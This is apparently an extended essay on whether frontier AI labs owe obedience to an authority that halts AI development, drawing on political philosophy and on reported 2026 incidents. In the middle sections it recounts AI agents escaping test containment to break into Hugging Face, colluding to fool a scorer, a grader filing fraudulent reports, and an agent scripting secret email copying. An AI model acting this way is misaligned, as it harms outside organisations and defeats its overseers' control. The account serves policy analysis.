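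Suppose a parliament bans further AI development. It judges such questions correctly in 75 cases out of 100, and a lab in its country does so in 85. If only knowledge counts, Raz's test exempts the lab from the ban. On Hershovitz's view, the ban can bind the lab if the parliament adopted it by a fair procedure, just as a law can bind an economist who voted against it and was right. The argument does not apply to a lab in another country, whose staff had no vote.

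Hershovitz holds that a fair procedure would lose its claim to obedience if it kept producing disasters. This limit gives a lab stronger grounds for refusing to build than for refusing to stop. The lab could invoke it if the parliament ordered it to continue a run that could kill a great many people. To defy an order to stop, the lab would have to show that doing without the model would itself be disastrous, which is much harder to show for a short pause than for a long moratorium.

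Raz concedes part of this. He says the value of taking part in government can justify accepting "some shortfall in other dimensions of performance", but he still thinks a democracy's legitimacy depends on its ability to make sound decisions. Hershovitz would accept a larger shortfall.

A supporter of Raz might argue that democratic decisions can pass his test for legitimate authority, because people have reason to respect the results of fair procedures, and obeying those results helps them act on their reasons. Hershovitz objects that the test would then fit every true theory of legitimacy and so would not compete with any of them. He also thinks that this misreads Raz, who would judge a drug law by whether it leads to better decisions about drugs. But someone who did not need Raz's theory to be distinctive could accept the wider test. The lab would then have a reason to respect fair joint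 decisions, and its knowledge of its own models would not be enough to exempt it.

### One rule for equals

These arguments suggest an objection to the split itself. People who live under the same rules are equals, and no group among them is generally better at settling moral questions that affect everybody, such as how much danger strangers should have to accept. Any rule on that question should therefore apply to everyone. An order that binds the public but exempts the best-informed companies gives them a privilege because of what they know.

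Common rules sometimes treat experts differently. Doctors may prescribe drugs that other people may not, and few patients find this insulting. But a legislature created that privilege, the conditions for getting it are public, and a regulator can take it away. A halt could work the same way if the rules let any lab that passed an open test apply for larger training runs. Under Raz's test, by contrast, nobody grants the exemption, and the lab may be the only party able to tell that it is exempt.

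Defenders of the split can reply that the best lab's exemption is not a legal privilege. The halting actor may write one rule for all five labs and enforce it against all of them, and the exemption means only that the best lab would not violate a duty to obey by ignoring the rule. This answers the complaint about unequal laws but does not fully answer the complaint about unequal power, because if the lab acted on its exemption, other people would have to live with the risk it had chosen.

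The objection also applies to a halt treaty that binds most states but not the most technically advanced ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other parties to acquire such weapons. Many of the others have long resented this, although the treaty requires the five to negotiate towards disarmament. A halt that let the most advanced AI countries continue would probably cause the same resentment, with no promise of disarmament to soften it.

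### Who may govern a shared risk

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) applies the idea of equal standing to AI in *Automatic Authorities*. He separates what power is for, how people use it and who holds it. Power can have a good purpose and still be held by the wrong people. He argues that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to govern it comes from those people.

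Lazar's example is the software that let smartphones trace contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. A central database would have helped health workers trace contacts by hand but reduced privacy. Apple and Google chose a decentralised system that could not support those workers. Lazar leaves open whether they chose well, but argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made the choice.

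A lab that decides alone whether to start a dangerous training run makes a similar choice with more at stake. Even if its scientists assess the danger perfectly, nobody authorised its directors to decide how much of it other people should bear. The objection applies equally to a halting actor that acts alone. A national government may have authority from its own voters, but the voters of other countries did not choose it. Nobody would have authorised a company that used its own powerful AI to stop all its rivals.

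Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, rejects the view that competence alone gives someone the right to exercise power. He compares democratic authorisation to consent, which can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Hershovitz does not rest democracy on consent, and thinks that few citizens have consented to the nearly unlimited power that governments claim. The difference matters for a lab that opposed a halt at every stage, because it has not consented to anything but may have had a fair chance to persuade the people who decided.

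Authorisation must also be public. Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer secretly choose 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. When one of them tells you to pick up litter, you have no way to find out whether she has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any. An actor that halted AI development under a secret agreement between intelligence services would lack authority for the same reason. The actor could still keep some evidence secret, because Lazar thinks it can be enough to show that its system for making decisions follows the rules, without explaining every decision.

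The hardest question for this view is who could authorise a worldwide halt. No world electorate exists, some governments do not answer to voters, and future generations cannot vote. If Lazar's standard is read strictly, perhaps no lab and no actor available to impose a halt meets it. But he allows that a good enough purpose can override the objection to acting without authority, provided that no less objectionable means would achieve something comparably valuable. Even then, the halt would be wrong in one respect, so a government that stopped a catastrophe without authority would have reason to seek it afterwards and to submit to other countries' control in the meantime.

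The labs could give the actor some of the authority it lacks by agreeing to obey it. Himma argues that people can bind themselves to an authority by mutual agreement if the agreement is fair, each gives something up in reliance on the others, and the authority decides competently and in good faith. He thinks this can bind even someone who would generally do better by relying on her own judgement. Five labs that signed such a pact could therefore owe obedience to a halting actor that knew less than any of them. Raz gives consent only a small role, and would mostly accept this only where the actor already met something like his test. Either way, the pact would give the actor authority only over those who signed it.

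### Force without a duty to obey

Perhaps a halt doesn't need authority in Raz's sense. A stranger may be justified in locking a person with a dangerous infection in a room, even though that person may have no duty to obey him. Star and Delmas report that Raz uses almost this example to distinguish justified force from authority. The service view can therefore grant that a halting actor may rightly stop a lab that has no duty to obey it. When two peers disagree about whether a run is dangerous, the chance that it is remains about even, and if the danger is a catastrophe, that chance is enough to justify cutting off the power.

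Other philosophers think legitimacy is mostly a justification for using force. Robert Ladenson's *In Defense of a Hobbesian Conception of Law* (1980) treats the right to rule as a justification for coercion that would otherwise be wrong. On his account, a government has this justification when it holds power and its subjects accept its use of that power, but the right alone gives no one a duty to obey. General public acceptance of a halt might therefore be enough to justify enforcing it, even if the five labs objected.

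Allen Buchanan's "Political Legitimacy and Democracy" (2002) sets stricter conditions. He calls a government legitimate if it is morally justified in making and enforcing rules, and separates this from political authority, which also includes a right to obedience. He doubts that governments generally have that further right and thinks political philosophers have given it too much attention. For Buchanan, a legitimate government must do a credible job of protecting basic human rights by means that respect them. Where democratic institutions are possible, it must also have democratic authorisation, because people who are fundamentally equal need a reason to accept that only some of them hold political power. On this account, an actor that halts AI development would not have to show that expert labs have a duty to obey it, but it would need democratic authorisation where such institutions are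 possible.

Himma would resist the separation. He thinks the state may coerce someone for breaking a rule only if breaking it was morally wrong, which requires a duty to follow it. Breaking it must also wrong whoever does the punishing. If a neighbour's child steals from you, she has wronged you, but it is normally up to her parents to punish her, because she owes them obedience.

This is plausible for punishment but not for prevention, since the infected man in the locked room has done nothing wrong. Even if labs had no duty to obey it, a halting actor could block shipments of chips or shut down a data centre to prevent a dangerous run, but it would find it harder to justify fining a lab for a run of 110 units that was plainly harmless. If the run was reckless, the lab wronged the people it endangered and may deserve punishment, but on Himma's argument somebody still has to explain why the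 halting actor should be the one to impose it.

### What a halt loses without the duty

If nobody had a duty to obey the halting actor, it would first lose willing compliance. Suppose inspectors catch nine in ten concealed runs. If all five labs see the order merely as an obstacle and each attempts a concealed run, the chance that at least one goes undetected is about 41 per cent. If four see the order as binding and only one lab attempts a run, the chance is 10 per cent. Buchanan could answer that people have other reasons to comply, including fear of penalties and the wish not to endanger anyone. These reasons would hold back most of the public, but they would do less to hold back a lab that was confident both that its run was safe and that nobody would find it.

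Evasion would also no longer be wrong in itself. A lab that moved a dangerous run abroad would still wrong the people it endangered, and a lab might still be wrong to lie to inspectors. But a lab that quietly completed a safe run beyond the inspectors' reach would not have wronged the halting actor. The actor would be justified in stopping the lab even though the lab might be within its rights to evade it. Hobbes accepted a conflict of this kind when he allowed that a man whom the sovereign justly condemns to death may still resist.

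Whether the lab has a duty to stop also affects third parties. If it does, a cloud company that rents it hidden computers helps it break that duty. Without the duty, the company does wrong only if it helps endanger people, and it usually cannot judge whether it is doing so. The service view can partly solve this problem, because the order is also directed at suppliers and investors, who know much less than the lab. The company may have to refuse the lab as a customer even if the lab would do nothing wrong by running the model. Given Raz's reply to Darwall, the company's reason may simply be that it should believe the halting actor's warning, but the lab would be refused either way.

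A weaker duty might restore more of what is missing. Himma mentions William Edmundson's view that people under a legitimate authority must not interfere with its efforts to carry out its orders, even if they have no duty to obey those orders. Applied to a halt, this would forbid a lab to bribe inspectors, falsify its records or block the door to its data centre, and forbid others to help it do so. The lab could still openly start a run above the limit, and the halting actor could shut it down.

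## Do AI labs judge the risks as well as those who would stop them?

A frontier lab that calls itself the halting actor's epistemic peer is claiming that its information is as good as the actor's, that it predicts the dangers of AI systems as well, and that it gives enough weight to the harm other people might suffer. A lab could easily be right about one of these and wrong about another. No halting actor exists yet, so nobody can compare its record with a lab's. The best evidence comes from similar cases: outsiders who have investigated a lab's systems, forecasters who have competed with AI specialists, and companies in other industries that study their own products.

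### What the labs knew about their own systems

Labs see their models before anyone else does, and some models never leave the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff trying out a model built for long tasks noticed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. People outside OpenAI could not have noticed these failures because they did not have the model.

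Most of what outsiders learn about AI risks depends on what the labs disclose or let them test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) misbehaved. The list includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from reports that the developer Anthropic published about its own models. Companies shared two more anonymously, and others come from METR's tests of models that companies let it use.

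But a lab can have the evidence without understanding it. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking abilities in what it believed was a sealed environment. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

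| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but those in charge of it do not know about the message board |
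| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the link |
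| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI had more of the evidence than anyone else, but for almost two months nobody there pieced it together. Raz's test compares the halting actor with the company, not with its best-informed team. So it matters whether knowledge reaches the people who can stop a run, and here it did not reach them in time.

Hugging Face knew that an AI system had broken in, but not which one. Hugging Face and the other company identified the system by comparing their findings. A halting actor that received reports from both might have identified it sooner, with information that neither company could have had alone.

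OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company already had such monitors in July but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, but the information was plausibly available at the time.

Anthropic's case supports this more directly. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July, and the two it had reached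 by then had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had the records for about three months without knowing what was in them, and found out within a day of starting to look. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that ran the test environment had realised that the models could reach the internet. In the lab's favour, no outsider could have searched those records so quickly, but Anthropic searched them only when prompted by another company's bad news.

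Late discovery continued after the summer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported in mid-October that OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four newest all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. One difficulty is that labs use AI models to check other AI models. In one of the June cases, an automated grader marked some of the offending answers correct and others incorrect. In an incident on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

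Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. That figure combines delays in discovering incidents with delays in disclosing them, which affect Raz's comparison in opposite ways. A lab that discovers an incident late judges its own systems less well than it thinks, while one that discovers it early and keeps quiet still knows more than the halting actor because it withheld the information.

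OpenAI has also failed to disclose an incident. In September, outside researchers reported that its agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes its explanation that it had considered the case similar to others it had already published, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

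The delays may be getting shorter. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an event from a few weeks earlier, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the cause was a side effect of training meant to make its models safer. A lab may find out promptly what its system did and still not know why, and it usually needs to know why to predict what a larger system will do.

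### What outsiders could find out

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two work at METR, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that they spent six days at the company and took no payment.

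Wijk and colleagues, three outside visitors with good access, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In its first public account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models broke in to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had described its first account as preliminary, and by late August it was also describing the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. Still, the visitors understood an important part of the episode at least as well as the lab had a month earlier.

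The investigators' access was limited. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later stages of the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well the company's safeguards worked. A body deciding whether to forbid the next training run would want to know all three. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not question it by then either.

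The company could also remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that official transport accident investigators have.

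The outsiders' understanding depended on how much material they received. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, then substantially expanded and revised their report after OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a set of 1,196. Even six days was short, since METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

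The outsiders also depended on the lab for analysis. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they used one of OpenAI's models to analyse it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A halting actor would need analytical tools it had good reason to trust, and might have to get them from the companies it was regulating.

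Outside testers are not always more careful than labs either. Irregular, an Israeli security company, provided the environment in Anthropic's tests and also oversaw tests in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Google caused incidents. Its chief executive blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. An actor that relied on such contractors when halting AI development would inherit their mistakes.

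### Who forecasts better

Information about today's models helps with the decision to halt only if it helps to predict what larger ones will do. The closest thing to a contest between insiders and outsiders on this is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held between June and October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes it. The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made their predictions alone, discussed them in teams, and then read and answered other teams' arguments. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

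The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent. Neither group changed its estimates much after months of argument.

The gap matters more for some decisions than for others. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 per cent chance to 240 million. Either figure would justify a great deal of caution. But the medicines and wealth lost in a halt lasting decades might outweigh its benefit if the lower estimate is right, and not if the higher one is.

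Nobody can yet say which group was right about extinction, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have resolved, and the institute checked those forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts had given 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025. The experts did better, but both groups had thought it very unlikely. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and short-term accuracy was not correlated with estimates of extinction risk.

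Specialists have continued to expect too little progress. In 2026 the institute said that recent results on AI tests suggested the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating it. This is evidence about what AI systems can do, but only indirect evidence about risk, because harm also depends on who uses a system, what protections surround it and whether it follows its instructions.

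A lab can be much better than outsiders at forecasting what its models will be able to do and still estimate the risk of disaster less accurately. Suppose a lab thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its next model will have some dangerous ability, and a 1 per cent chance that the ability would lead to a disaster. Outsiders put these chances at 20 per cent and 10 per cent. The lab's estimate of the risk is therefore 0.8 per cent, and the outsiders' is 2 per cent. If the lab is right about the ability and the outsiders are right about the consequences, the true risk is 8 per cent, so the outsiders' estimate is closer.

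The Hugging Face attack roughly fits this pattern. OpenAI knew that its models were good at hacking because it was measuring that skill. It had also tested the environment and wrongly thought it would contain them. Anthropic likewise expected its models to perform well but was wrong about whether they could reach the internet. Outside specialists did not foresee everything either. One of the three outside investigators titled a personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and called the attack a major warning shot.

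Surveys of AI researchers cover far more people than the tournament, but are weaker evidence of skill. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, for the research group AI Impacts. Depending on the wording, the median respondent gave a 5 or 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. But the answers were very sensitive to framing. Researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. People with firm knowledge of the subject would not give dates 69 years apart for two such similar questions.

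None of these groups is a frontier lab. Many of the tournament's experts worked on catastrophic risk professionally, and they may have chosen that work because they were already worried. Most of the surveyed researchers did not run large training runs. A lab could therefore forecast better than these groups did. If so, sealed forecasts published by an independent panel would show it, provided the labs had to predict what would go wrong as well as what their models could do.

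### The labs are not one judge

Lab leaders disagree widely about the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that such fears were "complete B.S." In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. The chief executive of Irregular, which has tested models for several of these companies, told a Bloomberg event that AI had almost no chance of wiping out humanity before 2030.

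These people were not all talking about the same event or period. Something can go very badly without killing everyone, and a danger that is negligible before 2030 might be large by 2050. But these differences don't fully explain the disagreement between LeCun and Amodei. Both had access to advanced models and excellent scientists. A lab that is confident in its own judgement therefore has to explain what it knows that equally well-informed rivals do not.

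Some staff also disagree with their employers about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told the *New York Times* there was about a 70 per cent chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the risks and have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

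People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff, and those who stay may have good reasons to disagree with them. The letter matters more for what it implies about how the company reaches its judgements. A lab's statement that its next run is safe is the outcome of an argument among people with different views and unequal power, and an outsider cannot tell from the statement how the argument went. If the scientists closest to the evidence lost to directors who wanted a launch, the lab's official judgement is worse than the one those scientists would have given.

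The halting actor cannot defer to the labs as a group, because they disagree with one another. But it can ask each lab and its dissenting staff the same questions and see where their answers differ.

### Who weighs the danger fairly

A lab earns money by releasing better models, while other people bear most of the danger. This probably affects the lab's judgement, but the effect is hard to measure in AI. Medicine provides a comparison, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products and independent bodies pay for others.

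*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. The sponsored studies reported favourable results on whether the product worked 1.27 times as often as the others, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Standard measures of trial quality did not explain the difference. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results, so the sponsored researchers seem to have judged the products more favourably than their own data warranted.

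Suppose that independent testers would clear 50 of 100 training runs. A lab whose tests came out favourable 1.27 times as often would clear about 64. If the independent testers were right, the 14 extra runs would all be dangerous. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the corresponding ratio for AI. A majority vote among labs would not cancel the bias, because every lab has the same reason to lean towards going ahead.

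Drug companies may fund products that are already likely to work, so some of the gap could reflect sensible choices. The review's evidence is weakest on reports of harm, the point most relevant to AI. The ratio there was 1.37, but the uncertainty ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be either more or less likely to report harm. The reviewers found few papers that compared harms.

AI labs also have some incentives that drug companies lack. A lab that announces its model is dangerously good at hacking also shows customers that the model is powerful. Lab staff and their families would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing accounts of their own failures, although OpenAI published some only after outsiders had exposed the failures.

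The Cochrane finding about conclusions may apply best to AI labs, because it concerns how people interpret facts they have already established. After describing its three incidents, Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give the models the right aims, and was cautiously optimistic that better controls could deal with the problem. It fairly pointed out that the models had been told they had no internet access. But one of them had continued its attack after recognising that the system was real, and a critic could draw a gloomier conclusion from the same facts. Anthropic may be right, but its interest in the answer is a good reason for someone else to check. It was discussing an independent review with METR.

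A lab can make mistakes that favour it without being biased. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have misunderstood the alert, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were thinking about money. Staff at a government laboratory could misunderstand an alert too.

A lab can give the decision to people with less of a stake in its profits. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which answers to the nonprofit that oversees the company, is one attempt to do this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, describes the committee as supposedly able to halt model releases and regards the July incident as the most significant test of that arrangement so far. Raz's comparison depends mainly on whether such a committee sees the evidence in time and has members who would accept a serious loss for the company. In late May, the relevant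 evidence had not reached the people responsible for security.

### The halting actor's own interests

An actor that halts AI development can be biased even if it doesn't share the labs' profit motive. A government may want to protect its own AI companies or its lead over a rival power. An agency that exists only to prevent AI disasters will lose its budget if people conclude that the danger is small. It will also tend to recruit people who were already worried, as the tournament's AI specialists may have been.

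Drug regulation also offers measured evidence of a regulator's bias. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked how strict the US drug regulator should be if it counted the harm of both approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial. They calculated that for advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly all patients quickly, the best figure would be about ten times as high. For some milder illnesses, they found the standard too lenient. The regulator was too cautious in some cases and too lenient in others because it applied one threshold to cases with very different stakes. A limit on the size of training runs has the same weakness.

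An actor that halts AI development should be much stricter than a drug regulator, because much more is at stake. But officials will hear from very few of the people who die for lack of a drug that AI would have helped discover, because those people won't know that the halt is the cause. Officials can therefore err in the opposite direction from a lab, by being too cautious, and the longer the halt lasts, the more harm this error can do.

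### Where a lab can plausibly claim to be a peer

A frontier lab can be at least as well informed about its own models as any outsider, and will often be better informed. The events of 2026 showed that this holds only if the lab examines the information it has and passes it to the people who decide. An actor that can halt development and has a right to inspect labs could close much of this information gap, as three investigators partly did in six days. It would probably be better than any single lab at noticing what incidents at several companies had in common.

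The lab and the halting actor are plausibly peers at forecasting catastrophe, but mainly because neither has shown any skill at it. Specialists have predicted some capabilities somewhat better than outsiders, though their forecasts were still much too low. There is no evidence that this advantage extends to estimating the risk of extinction. Each side can fairly say that the other knows no more than it does about the chance of disaster, but that is no reason to think a training run is safe.

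The lab's claim to judge the risks well is weakest when it weighs the danger to others. It would profit from a mistaken decision to continue, and the people at risk cannot remove its directors. In medicine, similar financial interests bias conclusions even when the methods look sound. Some actors that might halt development would be no better, particularly a government racing to build the same system. A coalition would probably weigh the danger and the losses from a long halt more fairly than the lab if its members had little to gain from any one company's success and its citizens would bear both. To match such a coalition, a lab would have to let people who did not profit from the decision choose whether to stop, and let outsiders see how they decided.

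## Can a lab that sees the danger stop on its own?

Suppose a frontier lab weighs the danger fairly and concludes that its next training run is too dangerous to start. If cancelling the run removes the danger, the lab can act on its own judgement and hardly needs a halting actor. The labs usually deny this. They say that a lab that stops alone loses too much ground, and that its stopping makes nobody safer because a less careful rival will soon build the same system. The labs' conduct in 2026 counts against the first claim, at least for stops of a few weeks, but has much less bearing on the second.

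### The pledge that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic once promised to stop on its own. In the change log of its safety policy, it says that in 2024 the promise was a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the company's safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

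Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

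An appendix still contains two narrower promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, which is where a common order would matter most.

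Anthropic wrote in the policy in February that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps that sentence. Anthropic could still decide against a pause, but it evidently does not think that pausing alone is always pointless.

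GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, a model that reached a danger threshold triggered expensive precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. A lab that must stop alone whenever it recognises a danger has a reason not to recognise it, which affects its judgement as well as what it can do. If an order stopped its rivals at the same time, the lab would lose less by being honest.

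*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose writer takes "significant responsibility" for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. This is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means that rivals could never safely rely on the pledge when making their own plans.

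### What Anthropic does alone and what it asks of others

In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause if well-resourced labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions", according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company conceded a lone pause would be easier to arrange, but said it would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. In a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

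A company that wants to keep going has an interest in saying that it cannot stop alone. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine. Employees have less reason to make that excuse. In late July, more than 1,200 people who work at frontier labs signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An early copy of the list, saved on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, 533 from Anthropic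 and 330 from OpenAI. The agreement among staff of competing companies is good evidence that the pressure exists, but it does not show that a lab cannot resist it.

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps and said which of them Anthropic would take by itself:

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's | Anthropic committed to this alone |
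| Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Other labs, with government support |
| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | Governments, including China's |

Amodei warned that some kinds of agreement between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back. Labs that all wanted to slow down might therefore need a government's permission before agreeing to do so. This gives them a reason to involve a government, but does not by itself give them a reason to obey one.

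Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly promised to match the evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. The steps that depended on governments got less support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

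By late November, the evaluators had started work at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he adds that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop", without making this conditional on what rivals do. He also concedes that a company that isn't leading can still pull others towards better safety practices, though less powerfully. That weakens the February argument that a careful lab loses most of its influence if it falls behind.

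The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also began, on its own, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long. That ratio is a rough measure of how much more restraint a willing lab will accept when its American rivals must accept it too. Neither rule would apply to Chinese labs.

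### What the labs stopped in practice

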